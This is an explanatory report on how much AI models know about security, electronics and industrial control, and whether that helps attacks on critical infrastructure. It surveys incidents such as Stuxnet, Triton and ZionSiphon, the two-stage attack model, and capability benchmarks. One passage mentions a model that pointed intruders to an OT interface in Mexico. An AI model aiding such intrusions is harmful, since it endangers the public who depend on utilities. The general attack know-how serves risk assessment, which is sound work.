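# AI models' knowledge of security and electronics, and the risk of attacks on critical infrastructure

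## How industrial control works and why damaging it takes engineering knowledge

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would seriously harm a society, such as electricity, water, fuel, transport and health care. Computers run most of it, starting pumps, opening valves and switching circuit breakers, and many of them are now on networks that people outside the plant can reach. Attackers have occasionally used such connections to black out parts of a country and to wreck machinery. General-purpose AI models learn computer security, electronics and control engineering from the same training that makes them useful to engineers. This knowledge is dual use, meaning that it can help attackers as well as defenders and engineers. How much it could help an attacker depends on what an attack on a plant requires.

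A language model is a program that continues a text one token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. Its developers fit its parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, by having it predict the next token across an enormous body of writing. By itself a model only produces text. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools that let it act. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents against industrial controllers, describes a loop in which the model selects one action, a separate program checks it and carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which then selects the next.

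### A tank, a pump and a controller

A village might get its water from a tank with a floor area of 10 square metres. The village draws 5 litres a second, and the pump that fills the tank delivers 15. To keep the level near 3 metres, engineers connect a level sensor and the pump to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that repeatedly reads sensors, runs a control program and sets valves, pumps or breakers. This PLC starts the pump when the level falls to 2.9 metres and stops it at 3.1. While the pump runs, the tank gains 10 litres a second and the level rises 1 millimetre a second, so the pump stops after 200 seconds. The village then takes 400 seconds to draw the level back down to 2.9 metres.

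The controller does this by repeating a short cycle many times a second. It reads the sensor, computes a command from its program and the values operators have entered (the 2.9 and the 3.1, called setpoints), and sends the command to the pump. The water responds, the sensor reading changes, and the next cycle starts from the new reading. Engineers call this a closed loop.

An industrial control system consists of controllers, sensors, operator screens and actuators (the pumps, valves and breakers that do the physical work). An operator uses supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) software to monitor a tank and its pump on a screen, perhaps along with hundreds of other pumps and valves. From the screen, the operator can change a setpoint or switch the pump from automatic to manual control. Nobody watches the tank in person all day, so the operator relies on the numbers on the screen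 to know its condition.

If the sensor sticks at 2.8 metres, the PLC keeps the pump running. With walls 4 metres high, the tank overflows 15 minutes after the true level passes 3.1 metres. Engineers guard against this with a safety instrumented system, a separate system that brings the process to a safe state when it passes a limit. On the village tank, a simple float switch at 3.6 metres does this job by cutting the pump's power, whatever the PLC commands. A refinery has dedicated safety controllers with their own sensors.

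Operational technology (OT) is the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment, while information technology (IT) handles office work such as email and invoices. A well-built plant separates the two, usually with a buffer network that allows only a few approved connections. On the OT side, the operator screens and engineering workstations come first, then the controllers, then the sensors and actuators. An intruder who starts from an office computer has to get through the buffer and these layers to reach the physical equipment.

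An intruder needs security knowledge to get onto the controller's network: how to find a weak password or a software flaw, how to move from one machine to the next, and how to avoid notice. Getting that far doesn't cause a spill. If the intruder commands the pump to stop, the PLC computes a new command a fraction of a second later and the pump starts again. If the intruder raises the upper setpoint to 5 metres, the float switch cuts the power at 3.6 metres and somebody drives out to see why. The same thing happens on real controllers. Zhou and colleagues note that a change a PLC accepts may not affect the process, the control program may overwrite it, or it may fail to sustain any physical condition. Fewer than a third of their 240 trials with AI agents ended in a lasting harmful effect.

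To do harm on purpose, the intruder also needs enough knowledge of electronics and control engineering to predict what a change in the controller will do to the machinery. Some of this knowledge is in textbooks, such as how a compressor fails and what excess pressure does to a pipe. The rest is specific to the plant, including which output on a controller drives which valve, where the protective limits sit, and what a contractor rewired years ago without updating the drawings. Even the addresses vary between controllers. Zhou and colleagues point out that the same pump command may have a readable name on one PLC and only a number on another.

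### Intrusion first, then an attack fitted to the process

*The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain* (Assante and Lee, 2015) puts the two kinds of knowledge into one sequence. A kill chain lists the steps an attack has to complete, each of which gives the defender a chance to stop it. Three analysts at Lockheed Martin had drawn one up for ordinary computer intrusions in 2011. Assante and Lee both taught industrial security at the SANS Institute, an American training organisation. They thought the Lockheed Martin version was a good foundation but did not apply directly to industrial plants, so they added a second stage.

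The first stage is the intrusion, which they class as espionage. The attackers study the target, choose a way in, enter, set up a way to return, and explore the network. This exploration is important for later stages because companies keep much of the information about their industrial processes on ordinary office networks. A supplier or maintenance contractor may hold the same files. An intrusion that requires only security skills can therefore yield much of the engineering knowledge specific to the site, and defenders who treat a breach of the office network as an IT problem may miss that the intruders came for this knowledge.

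The second stage may begin long after the first and happens mostly out of the victim's sight. The attackers develop an attack for the particular process, test it on the same or similar equipment, and only then deliver it. Assante and Lee consider the test essential. Even a crude attempt to flood a control network with traffic needs some testing to confirm that it works there, and a more ambitious attack may require buying the physical equipment, a purchase that governments can sometimes detect. The attack often has supporting parts, such as false readings that keep the operators from noticing it.

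Assante and Lee write that the difficulty of an attack depends on the security of the system, the process under control, the design of its safety protections and the effect the attacker wants. Stopping a control system from working is much easier than making the process misbehave in a planned way. Doing the latter and keeping the option to do it again is harder still. The operators of Havex, a malware campaign that ran for at least three years and gathered data from thousands of industrial sites, completed the first stage, but when Assante and Lee wrote, nobody had documented them attempting the second.

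The scheme has weaknesses, and the two authors acknowledge the main ones. Attackers can skip the first stage if a plant has connected its controllers directly to the internet. They can also cause harm by accident, since a routine search for devices on a control network may disable a communication card. Finally, the scheme rests on two worked cases, and only Stuxnet reached the second stage.

### Attackers who knew the machinery

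If the second stage is the hard part, most attackers probably lack the engineering knowledge it requires. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *APT and financial attacks on industrial organizations in Q2 2026* (2026), a quarterly review by the industrial security team of the Russian company Kaspersky, takes roughly this view (an APT, or advanced persistent threat, is a patient and usually state-backed group). Many recent attempts on industrial automation seemed to the team "timid, lazy, or clumsy" compared with those of twenty years ago. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how*, an article about the same review, argues more bluntly that sending a command to an industrial controller has been easy for years, and that knowledge of what the command will do to the machine is the "scarce ingredient".

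Stuxnet fits this view best. Researchers mostly observed the malware in 2010, though the campaign may have begun in 2006 or 2007, and it reportedly destroyed uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. The plant's network reportedly had no outside connection, so somebody may have carried the code in on a laptop or a USB stick, knowingly or not. According to Assante and Lee, investigators believe the attackers then collected information for a long time, until they knew the control system as well as the engineers on site, or better. The version that could do damage came only after that, and it acted only where it found particular controllers under particular conditions. Very few organisations could have combined the knowledge this required: how a centrifuge fails, how this plant had arranged its centrifuges, and how to keep the failure from looking like sabotage.

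The attacks on Ukraine's power grid required less engineering knowledge than sabotaging centrifuges, and their effects were correspondingly brief. In December 2015, intruders who had spent months inside the networks of three regional electricity distributors used the operators' own control software to open circuit breakers. About 225,000 customers lost power for some hours, until crews closed the breakers by hand. A year later, malware that could send commands directly to substation equipment cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour. The attackers had to know how a utility switches its network and which breakers to open. Operators know this, and a patient intruder can learn a fair amount of it by watching them work.

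Whoever wrote fast16 knew more physics than either, though the tool never controlled industrial equipment. The security company SentinelOne uncovered it in 2026, and its core components date to 2005. It spread through Windows networks and made small changes to the results of engineering simulation software, without any warning to the engineers. Help Net Security reports that Symantec, another security company, found three separate mechanisms for corrupting the calculations. One acted only in simulations of explosion and compression at densities that uranium or plutonium reaches inside a weapon, and another affected a calculation that applies only to high explosives. According to SecurityWeek's *Pre-Stuxnet Sabotage Malware ‘Fast16’ Linked to US-Iran Cyber Tensions*, the name also appeared in a leak of hacking tools from the US National Security Agency, and SentinelOne found evidence that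 the United States may have developed it.

What fast16 achieved is unknown. Security Affairs' *Fast16* quotes SentinelOne as saying that it could not identify every program the tool was meant to alter. Its likely candidates include software for building design and coastal modelling, as well as the package for modelling explosions. Kaspersky ICS CERT infers that somebody used the tool in earnest, because its developers kept adding support for more versions of the target software, and this seems right. Still, fast16 is indirect evidence about power stations and waterworks. It shows that a well-funded team had rare knowledge in 2005 and used it, but it doesn't show how much knowledge someone needs to break a pump.

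The refrigeration sabotage at an Israeli food producer, which came to light in the second quarter of 2026, is a more relevant case. The cold rooms were warming up, and the engineers who came to fix them expected a mechanical fault. Cooling Post's *Cyber attacker targets refrigeration plant*, drawing on the security firm Profero, reports that they found altered setpoints and safety limits, valves switched out of automatic control, and a changed password that locked them out of the central controller. On the older of the plant's two refrigeration systems, the intruder had changed only settings, and the engineers restored it the same night. On the newer one, the intruder had also erased the controller's configuration and interfered with the valves that hold the gas pressure. Refrigerant escaped through the relief valves, and three compressors could not be saved. No malware ran on the controllers.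 Profero attributes the attack to Cyber Isnaad Front, a persona that it says the Iranian state directs.

Kaspersky ICS CERT concludes from this that the attacker had a considerable understanding of how modern industrial refrigeration works, including its weak points in functional safety. That is the most likely explanation, but Kaspersky infers the knowledge from the damage, and an intruder who erases a configuration and forces valves more or less at random will sometimes break something expensive. The relief valves opened, as a designer would want, and it isn't obvious that the attacker planned on that. The case for an expert attacker would be stronger if the attacker had done the same thing twice.

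### Attempts that fell short

The Triton malware complicates the simple claim that attackers fail because they lack expertise, since its makers were clearly skilled. In 2017, intruders at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia reached the safety instrumented system and loaded their own code into its controllers. To do that, they had to understand the internal workings of a proprietary safety controller, which takes serious skill in electronics and embedded software. A fault in their code then caused the safety system to shut down the plant, as it was designed to do, and people investigating the shutdown found the malware. Nobody has publicly established what the attackers meant to do to the process after disabling its protection. On the two-stage account, this looks like a failure of testing, because the attackers had the knowledge but had apparently not tried their code on a close enough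 copy of the target.

ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water treatment and desalination plants, was by contrast faulty and unfinished. The security company Darktrace analysed it, and The Hacker News (2026) dates its first detection to 29 June 2025, just after the twelve-day war between Israel and Iran. It was clearly meant to cause harm. SecurityWeek's *ZionSiphon Malware Targets ICS in Water Facilities* reports an encoded line in the sample about poisoning a population, and the code names chlorine and pressure as the things to manipulate. The part that spread the malware by USB stick worked, but Help Net Security reports that a logic error in the check for whether it had reached a target made it delete itself. The routine for raising chlorine and flow only found a configuration file and added a block of text to it, and support for industrial communication protocols was partial at best.

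Accounts differ on how close ZionSiphon came to working. Manufacturing Business Technology's *Malware Targets Unique Elements of Industrial Control Systems* quotes Jacob Krell of the firm Suzu Labs, who says that Darktrace found one of the sabotage routes fully implemented. Help Net Security describes support for the protocol used in that route as partial, though it also reports Darktrace's view that a working ZionSiphon could have done real damage. Even a complete routine for sending values to a controller would have needed the right values and the right destination, which differ from plant to plant.

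ZionSiphon proves less about know-how than its place in the argument suggests. The fault that stopped it was an ordinary programming mistake, which knowledge of water chemistry would not have fixed. The missing sabotage routine is better evidence, because the author finished the part that needs general computing skill and left the part that needs plant knowledge nearly blank. But Darktrace's analysts thought the sample might be a development build (Sivesind, 2026, *ZionSiphon*), in which case the author may not have written that part yet.

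### Disruption that takes little skill

A good deal of the trouble at industrial sites requires no second stage. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *A brief overview of the main incidents in industrial cybersecurity. Q2 2026* (2026) counts 163 incidents that victims confirmed in that quarter and notes a rise in attacks meant to cause physical damage. It attributes much of the problem to limited security budgets, particularly at water utilities, which tend to be small.

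Some of the incidents hardly required an intrusion. In the United States, gauges that measure the fuel in storage tanks were online with no password, and attackers changed the displayed fuel levels but caused no physical damage. In 2025, attackers gained access to water facilities in five Polish towns and in some cases changed the operating parameters of equipment, which put the water supply at risk. A student in Taiwan stopped four high-speed trains for 48 minutes by sending an emergency signal over the railway's radio system, whose settings had apparently not changed in 19 years. He used equipment bought online, and an accomplice supplied some of the settings. Attackers have also reached exposed controllers at American utilities since at least March 2026, according to the FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026).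 The World Economic Forum (2026) reports that several of these cases caused operational disruption and financial loss.

An attacker can also stop production without touching OT. Mackay Sugar in Australia disclosed an attack on 10 June 2026 that shut down milling at two sites, and its investigation found an intruder in parts of the company's IT. Modern plants depend on office systems to schedule deliveries and move goods. Ransomware, which scrambles a victim's files and demands payment to restore them, can therefore stop a factory even when its controllers still work.

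The case that most challenges the know-how argument is Køge in Denmark, where a cyber incident ended in a ruptured water main. Kaspersky ICS CERT mentions it as an example of poorly protected utilities and doesn't suggest that it took special skill. A water main is about as simple as industrial equipment gets. Anyone can guess that too much pressure is bad for a pipe, but few people know what ruins a gas centrifuge. The engineering knowledge an attacker needs therefore increases with the complexity of the process and the quality of its protections, as Assante and Lee's list of factors would lead one to expect. At a small waterworks with an open connection, an attacker may need very little.

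But most of the easy attacks produced false readings, delays or a few hours of manual work. An exposed controller lets an attacker skip the first stage but doesn't help with the second, and an attacker who gets in that way often knows less about the plant than one who has spent months in its files. In the 2000 sewage attack at Maroochy Shire in Australia, by contrast, the culprit sent commands from a car with a laptop and specialised SCADA equipment, disabled pumping stations and released untreated sewage into parks and waterways. Infosecurity Magazine classes him as an insider, and an insider has both access and a working knowledge of the pumps.

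### Other reasons such attacks are rare

Help Net Security argues, in part, that many people want to destroy a plant but few succeed, because learning how takes years in an industry. The intent does seem common. *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, lists several attacks on water systems, including an attempt in April 2020 to poison Israeli water by raising its chlorine level.

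Other factors also keep the number of damaging attacks low. Governments that could wreck a plant often prefer quiet access to it, and Assante and Lee observe that espionage is in many cases worth more to the attacker than destruction. Criminals make money from ransoms, not from damaging equipment. Protection also sometimes works. A Swedish minister said in April 2026 that a thermal power plant's built-in security had defeated an attack on its control systems the year before. Staff can often take over by hand, as they did for about 16 hours at the water plant in Minot, North Dakota, when ransomware reached its SCADA system in March 2026. The city said the water stayed safe throughout. Lack of know-how probably explains much of why attacks like Stuxnet are rare. For most smaller targets, its effect is hard to separate from that of lack of motive, and nobody seems to have tried to measure the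 two separately.

Kaspersky ICS CERT predicts that AI tools will soon make up the difference between today's careless attackers and the specialists of twenty years ago. It reasons that industrial firms are bringing more and more OT problems to public models, that the models learn about the field as a result, and that attackers will eventually use that knowledge. As an early sign, it cites an intrusion in Mexico where a model pointed the attackers to an OT interface, though they failed to get through.

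The middle step is doubtful. An engineer's question does not change the model that answers it. It can add to a later model's knowledge only if the developer trains on the conversation, and Kaspersky gives no evidence that this is happening on any scale. The prediction could still be right without that step, since models can learn from textbooks on refrigeration and water treatment, which have long been public. Knowledge of a particular plant is harder to get. At the Israeli food plant, experienced refrigeration engineers who had the electrical drawings and were working at the cabinet still needed days to rebuild the erased controller, because they had to trace every wire to find out what it did.

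## How models learn security and electronics in training

Models learn from textbooks on refrigeration and water treatment during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which they learn to predict the next token of text. The text comes from much of the public web, many books and a lot of computer code. Developers publish little about what these collections contain, but they very probably include material that is public in bulk, such as equipment manuals, lecture notes, programming forums and the databases in which researchers report software flaws. Nobody needs to select this material for its subject. A model predicts the next number in a worked example about a pump more accurately if its parameters capture how flow, area and level relate, so training pushes the parameters towards capturing that relationship.

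Models learn about security the same way, and much of what they learn comes from defenders. A vulnerability report typically describes a flaw, the software versions that have it and the fix, and public code repositories often hold both the faulty and the corrected code. Both people who patch the software and people who attack unpatched machines need this information. Model developers can filter out such material before training or try to remove the knowledge afterwards, but much of that knowledge also makes the model useful to programmers.

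Less public training material exists for electronics and control engineering than for security. Much of electronics is recorded in diagrams, and *MMCircuitEval* (2025), a set of 3,614 questions on circuit design, attributes the weak scores of that year's models mainly to a shortage of circuit material in the paired images and text that developers train on. Companies also tend to keep their PLC programs private. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) based a test of PLC programming on 2,201 industrial project files, drawings and manuals, but left the confidential ones out of the public release. Models are therefore likely to know more about security than about industrial plants.

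### From text to action

After pretraining alone, a model only continues text. If given a question about a relay, it might answer it or write more questions like those in an exam paper. Developers next train the model on examples of requests with good responses, so that it answers questions and follows instructions. This adds fairly little knowledge, but it makes the model's existing knowledge much easier to access.

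Reinforcement learning comes after that. The developer sets the model a task, lets it make many attempts, has a program grade them, and adjusts the parameters so that the choices in the better attempts become more likely. Coding suits this method because a computer can easily grade the result by compiling the program and running tests on it. When the model also has tools, it learns habits that an agent needs and textbooks don't teach, such as reading files, running a command, looking at the error and trying something else.

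*RTL-Interact* (2026) describes a chip-design model with 32 billion parameters. Its developers first trained it to imitate a larger model working with chip-design tools, then trained it by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning raised its first-attempt success on a hard set of design problems by about 6 percentage points, to 48.7%, which is 2 points above the larger model. The model already solved more than 40% of the problems before this step, so reinforcement learning improved its use of skills it mostly already had.

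Models can learn skills useful for attacks from training tasks that don't involve attacking anything. For example, to fix software that crashes on certain files, a model has to find out what in the file causes the crash, trace how that data reaches the faulty line, and run the program to confirm the explanation. Someone trying to break into the same software starts with the same work. Turning the crash into control of a machine takes further skills, but those are also largely programming and patience. Training that rewards the repair therefore also strengthens the skills it shares with the attack.

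Anthropic said in April 2026 that it had not explicitly trained its Claude Mythos Preview model to find and exploit software flaws, and that the ability followed from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. This is plausible because finding flaws overlaps so much with ordinary coding, but it is hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic doesn't publish its training tasks, and a large collection of coding exercises could easily include some about security even if nobody meant to teach the model to attack systems. If the explanation is right, a developer can't prevent a model from learning the skill just by leaving attacks out of training. It would also have to give up some of the coding ability that customers pay for.

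It is less clear that the same happens with machinery. A computer can grade a million programs overnight, but developers can't let a model make thousands of attempts at running a real waterworks. Reinforcement learning on physical processes therefore needs simulators, which take work to build and always leave something out. This suggests that models will be better with software than with industrial plants, at least until developers train them on good simulators at scale. How much of this training developers have done isn't public.

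### Recalling, solving and acting

Knowing a fact, solving a problem with it and acting correctly on real equipment are different abilities. The village tank from the previous section can illustrate all three. An examiner might ask why the pump starts at one water level and stops at a higher one. The answer, found in any introductory textbook, is that with a single switching level, every ripple on the water would turn the pump on or off.

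Solving a problem also takes calculation. The manufacturer might allow the pump only four starts an hour, and an engineer has to choose the gap *h* between the two levels. The level rises 1 millimetre a second with the pump on and falls 0.5 millimetres a second with it off, so one full cycle lasts *h*/0.001 + *h*/0.0005 = 3,000*h* seconds, with *h* in metres. Four starts an hour means a cycle of 900 seconds, so the gap has to be at least 0.3 metres. The present gap of 0.2 metres is too small because it leads to six starts an hour. The engineer then writes a control program with the new levels in it.

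The program may still fail on the real tank. The sensor may report centimetres where the program uses metres, the pump may need 20 seconds to reach full flow, or somebody may have left the pump in manual control. Acting correctly means checking that each command had its effect and, if it didn't, working out why.

Models do best at recall. *CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026) found that models knew the terminology of electrical substations but struggled to change the state of a live system without specialised tools. Researchers have mostly tested the three abilities separately, with different models and questions of different difficulty, so the scores below don't show exactly how much performance drops beyond recall.

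### Quizzes about security

The best-known test of recall in security is the cyber part of *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The cyber part has 1,987 questions with four options each. The questions are meant to test knowledge close to what an attacker would need without revealing anything dangerous in itself. One purpose of the benchmark is to measure how well methods of removing knowledge from models work.

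GPT-4, a leading model at the time, got about 55% of the cyber questions right. Random guessing would get 25%, since each question has four options. If a model knows a fraction *k* of the answers and guesses the rest, its score is *k* + 0.25(1 − *k*), so a score of 55% corresponds to a *k* of 0.4. This is a simplification, because models can often rule out an option without knowing the answer, but it shows how much guessing can raise a middling score on a four-option test.

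Researchers have largely switched from quizzes to practical tasks for measuring attack skill. Keppler and colleagues describe this shift from static to interactive tests, such as hacking exercises in which the agent must retrieve a hidden piece of text, or attempts to reproduce known flaws in real software. These tests measure the third ability directly, at least for IT. WMDP is still a reasonable check on whether someone has removed knowledge from a model, which is closer to its original purpose.

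### Circuits, boards and chips

Electronics has no single standard test, and results vary widely by task. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Homework Assessment in Circuit Analysis* (2025) found that GPT-4o, then one of the leading models that accept images, could not reliably list the parts in a circuit diagram and explain how they connect. On *AMSbench* (2025), Google's Gemini named component types with 94% accuracy, but the best model reached only 58% on questions about trade-offs in a circuit's performance.

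A year later, models were much better at textbook circuit problems. *CircuitReason-1k* (Yang, An and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 1,000 problems from university textbooks and problem collections, each with at least one diagram, and counted an answer as correct only if every requested quantity was right. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 84.8%. Qwen3.5 scored 84.3% and Kimi K2.6 scored 84.0%, and both are open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A company therefore cannot restrict access to textbook circuit analysis by putting safeguards on its own models.

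All nine models did worse on problems with long chains of dependent steps than on problems with routine chains. GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 88% to 80%. Some of the mistakes were ones that students commonly make, such as giving a power of 25 watts instead of 12.5 after dropping a factor of one half. Yang and colleagues tested only models, and human baselines are scarce throughout this field, so it is unclear whether 84.8% is better or worse than a typical electrical engineer would score ten years out of university.

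A picture test also mixes two kinds of failure, as *CircuChain* (2026) points out, because a model may misread the diagram or reason badly about a diagram it has read correctly. *CircuChain* separates the two by giving the circuits as text. *SGAnalog* (2026), which uses circuits from open-source chips, scores the reading on its own. Claude Fable 5 did best, transcribing 56.1% of the schematics exactly. The other models' most common errors were in the wiring. A model that got the connections right also read the transistor dimensions almost perfectly.

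The test then scores the model's own choice of transistor sizes, and the models ranked differently on this part. Claude Sonnet 5, whose exact-transcription rate was only 19.7%, scored 85.4 out of 100. Claude Fable 5 scored 31.8, partly because it sometimes proposed no sizes, which scored zero. Reading a circuit and designing one seem to be separate skills, and a single score for "electronics" would hide that.

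A model that recognises a circuit can also appear to understand it. *Razavi-Bench* (2026) tested 73 models, released over 30 months, on 50 questions written by an analog circuit designer named Razavi. Some of the circuits look like well-known ones but differ in a way that changes how they work. Models tended to identify the circuit before analysing it. The strongest then checked the individual devices, while most of the others continued to treat the circuit as the familiar one. Somebody relying on one of these weaker models to interpret a plant's modified wiring would get a confident description of the standard version.

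Models found designing circuit boards much harder than solving textbook problems. *HWE-Bench* (Qiu, Xiao and Pan, 2026) gave models the functional requirements and manufacturers' datasheets for 300 real designs from open hardware projects and asked for a complete schematic of each. A program checked the connections, and a simulator then checked that voltages and currents stayed within safe limits. The best model passed 8.15%, far below the 85% reached on textbook problems. Newer models have since overtaken the latest ones tested, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The test also used a fixed sequence of prompts, so an agent that could simulate and correct its own design would probably do better.

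Digital chip design is closer to programming because engineers describe the hardware in a text language, so models are better at it. *ChipCraftBrain* (2026) puts the best results above 95% on VerilogEval-Human, a set of 156 short problems whose solutions average 16 lines. CVDP, a newer collection from the chip company NVIDIA, has 783 problems and includes repairing and modifying existing designs. Its makers argued that the older sets were increasingly saturated and too narrow, according to *Agentic Hardware Design as Repository-Level Code Evolution* (2026). The 32-billion-parameter model scored 48.7% on the first attempt on CVDP and 80.3% on a later version of VerilogEval.

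Lenient tests may also partly explain high scores in chip design. *GateTruth* (2026) reports an audit of RTLLM, another widely used benchmark, in which researchers planted faults in correct designs and ran the official tests on them. The tests caught only about 56% of the faults. A model can therefore pass with a design that wouldn't work, and nobody knows how often this happens.

### Professional engineering work

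Few attackers need to design an amplifier, but they would have to make sense of a plant's documents, which are more like those in *PLE* (Han, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026). In that paper, an agent gets a project folder with an average of 61 files and has to produce what a practising engineer would hand in. Of the 85 tasks, 27 are electrical. One is to choose cable sizes for 32 circuits in a building, within limits on current and voltage drop. Some files are outdated versions, so the agent also has to work out which document applies.

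Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest of the 14 models, with 50.6% overall and 50.7% on the electrical tasks. GPT-6 Astra came second with 48.3% overall. The scoring method explains much of the gap to a perfect score. Most of the design tasks are scored as 0.4*p* + 0.6*GO*, where *p* is the share of all requirements that the design meets, *O* is the quality of the design relative to a simple compliant one, and *G* is 1 if the design meets every safety and feasibility requirement and 0 otherwise. A design that meets 91% of its requirements but fails one about safety therefore scores 0.36. Claude Opus 5.5's designs met 91% of their requirements on average, but only 41.3% of the designs met every safety and feasibility requirement.

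Low scores on this test are partly a result of how the tasks were made. Han and colleagues built about half of them by having an agent running Claude Opus 5 attempt each one, then making it harder until the agent no longer did well. The test is better evidence of how the models rank than of how much of an engineer's job they can do.

Newer models do better on comparable work. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of long engineering tasks, Claude Fable 5.2 leads in physical engineering, with GPT-6 Astra second at 57.3%. Across all the benchmark's fields, Claude Fable 5.2 averages 54.6%, or 68.3% when only the best of eight attempts at each task counts. Someone with a good simulator could try eight versions and keep the best. On a running plant, the seven worse attempts would also have consequences, and the operators might notice them.

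### Programs for controllers

PLC programming is the most relevant of these skills because PLC programs control physical equipment such as pumps. Early work focused on getting models to write code that compiles. LLM4PLC, a 2024 system, checked the model's code with a compiler and with formal verification, which mathematically proves that a program has a stated property. A later system, Agents4PLC, divided the planning, coding and checking among several agents.

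Code that compiles may still do the wrong thing. In *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 301 programming tasks. They ran each program alongside a correct one and compared the outputs after every scan (one pass through the controller's cycle). Across all models and methods, 84% of the programs compiled but only 72% behaved correctly. When models wrote the code directly, they succeeded on 87% of tasks whose reference solution had at most 20 lines, but on only 49% of those whose solution had more than 80.

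Some of the errors are easy to miss. In one task, the program had to shift a row of four bits by one place. GPT-4o's version performed the steps in the wrong order, which copied the new bit into all four places. The outputs were wrong for two scans, and then a reset erased the wrong values. The error might not matter in a slow process like filling a tank, but it could on a fast machine. A check of only the final outputs would have passed 98 of the 157 faulty programs in one set.

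Chen and colleagues also built a procedure in which a model writes several versions of a program, repairs those that don't compile, and chooses among them using tests it wrote itself. This raised the share of correct programs from 74.6% to 83.3% without further training. An attacker can do the same, so a model's first-attempt score understates how much it can help someone who has time to check its work.

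Running the code against a simulated plant is a more demanding test than comparing outputs. PLCWorld has 100 tasks that involve moving devices and handling workpieces, and its simulator varies conditions such as response times to produce 473 cases. Easy tasks cover a single function, while hard ones combine several independent jobs that share equipment and have many more signals. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 84% of both the easy and the medium cases, but in 24.5% of the hard ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved nearly all the easy cases but did worse than GPT-5.5 on the hard ones.

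In a typical failure, the program commands a gripper to close, waits for a fixed time and raises a lift. If the gripper is a little slow, though still within its specification, the lift goes up without the workpiece. The commands are in the right order, but the program never checks that the gripper is holding anything. Such mistakes can also be unsafe, so Kim and colleagues counted breaches of safety rules separately. On hard tasks that involved moving devices, 65% of the GPT-5.5 programs that ran broke at least one safety rule.

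Adding a system of checks to GPT-5.5 didn't consistently improve on the model alone, in tests of adapted versions of LLM4PLC, Agents4PLC and two similar systems. One program from Agents4PLC passed all the checks that the system had generated for it but then got stuck, because it waited for confirmation that a workpiece had arrived before letting go of it. The same model had produced the program and the checks, and both relied on the same misreading of the sensor, so the checks missed the error.

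These results probably understate what current agents can do. In the main comparison, the models answered once, without tools and without seeing the simulation, and GPT-5.5 is no longer among the strongest models. But nobody has checked the simulator against physical equipment, and it leaves out contact forces and bending. Four practitioners reviewed the tasks for realism but didn't attempt them, so there is no human score here either.

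### The right code for the wrong controller

Models' knowledge of particular manufacturers' equipment is also unreliable. Controllers from different makers often use different protocols, so a software library written for one maker's protocol may not work with another's. Rashid, Hira and Rath (2026), in *Real Package, Wrong Controller*, examined 883 scripts that models had written in an earlier study of attacks on PLCs. They looked for scripts using a library whose documentation doesn't cover the maker of the intended controller.

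By the main count, 14.2% of the 833 scripts aimed at a single maker had this fault and used the unsuitable library to communicate. By the widest count, the share was 20.4% of all 883 scripts. The errors rarely involved invented software packages, a known problem with models. In a smaller sample, a check for invented packages and functions missed 28 of the 29 scripts with this kind of industrial error. The code would have looked right to a reader who knew programming but not controllers.

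The 14.2% figure is uncertain. Rashid and colleagues took the intended maker from the file names. For the 318 scripts where they could also infer it from the code, the rate was 23.9% by file name and 11.6% by code. Their checker covers only 7 of 24 common industrial libraries, so it may have missed cases. It may also have overcounted, because an unlisted combination doesn't always fail in practice. None of the 28 human-written files they could check had the fault, but that is too few for a comparison, and most of the human-written collection was the libraries' own source code and tests, which naturally use the right library.

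Documentation can also correct this kind of error. In *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion*, Kersting and Benndorf (2026) cite earlier work in which models that could look things up in technical documents wrote PLC code that followed the manufacturer's rules and mostly compiled. They add that these systems had no lasting knowledge of the specific plant, and propose supplying it from the plant's own files. An intruder would have to steal those files, which the plant's engineers already have.

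### Memorised answers and the distance to uplift

A test's questions and answers may have been in a model's pretraining data, a problem known as contamination. The risk is obvious for problems from published textbooks, such as those Yang and colleagues used. It also applies to the tasks Chen and colleagues used, since 171 of the 301 came from the public code site GitHub. They hid the correct programs from the models during the test, but the programs may already have been in the pretraining data. Reviewers revised some of the tasks and programs, which may reduce the effect.

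Test makers have several ways to stop models from scoring well by memorising answers. Han and colleagues keep 56 of their 85 tasks private. Kim and colleagues wrote new tasks with new numbers and layouts. Circuits that look like familiar ones but have different answers can expose a model that relies on the familiar pattern. None of these methods is completely reliable, but a model that does well on unpublished or altered problems has probably learned something more general than the answers.

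In assessing misuse risk, contamination matters less for tests of recall than for other tests, because an attacker can get a memorised dangerous fact from a model whether or not the model can reason about it. Memorisation is more misleading in tests of whether a model can handle problems it hasn't seen, and a modified plant presents many such problems.

Even an uncontaminated quiz score is a poor measure of uplift, which is how much more an attacker achieves with a model than with the other means available. A model that answers every question in a textbook on pumps gives little uplift to somebody who owns the textbook and has time to read it. It may help a person who wouldn't know which book to open, because it can find the relevant page and explain it. Measuring how much it helps would require comparing people's performance on the same task with and without the model, rather than testing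 the model alone.

A model that scores low on these tests could still help an attacker. Most of the tests leave the model on its own, often with one attempt and no manual. An attacker who knows some control engineering could correct the model's mistakes and supply the missing facts, while the model does the parts that the attacker finds slow.

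## Finding software flaws and moving through networks

Much of the slow work in an attack on a plant comes before the intruder reaches a controller. The intruder first has to find a vulnerability, a flaw that lets an outsider do something the software's makers didn't intend, and write an exploit, the code that takes advantage of it. The exploit often gives control of only one unimportant machine. That machine may hold a password or a trusted connection that the intruder can use to take over a second machine. The intruder then searches that one in turn, and continues until a machine gives access to the systems that run the plant. Models learn this kind of computer work more easily than they learn how machinery behaves.

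### Single challenges and the time horizon

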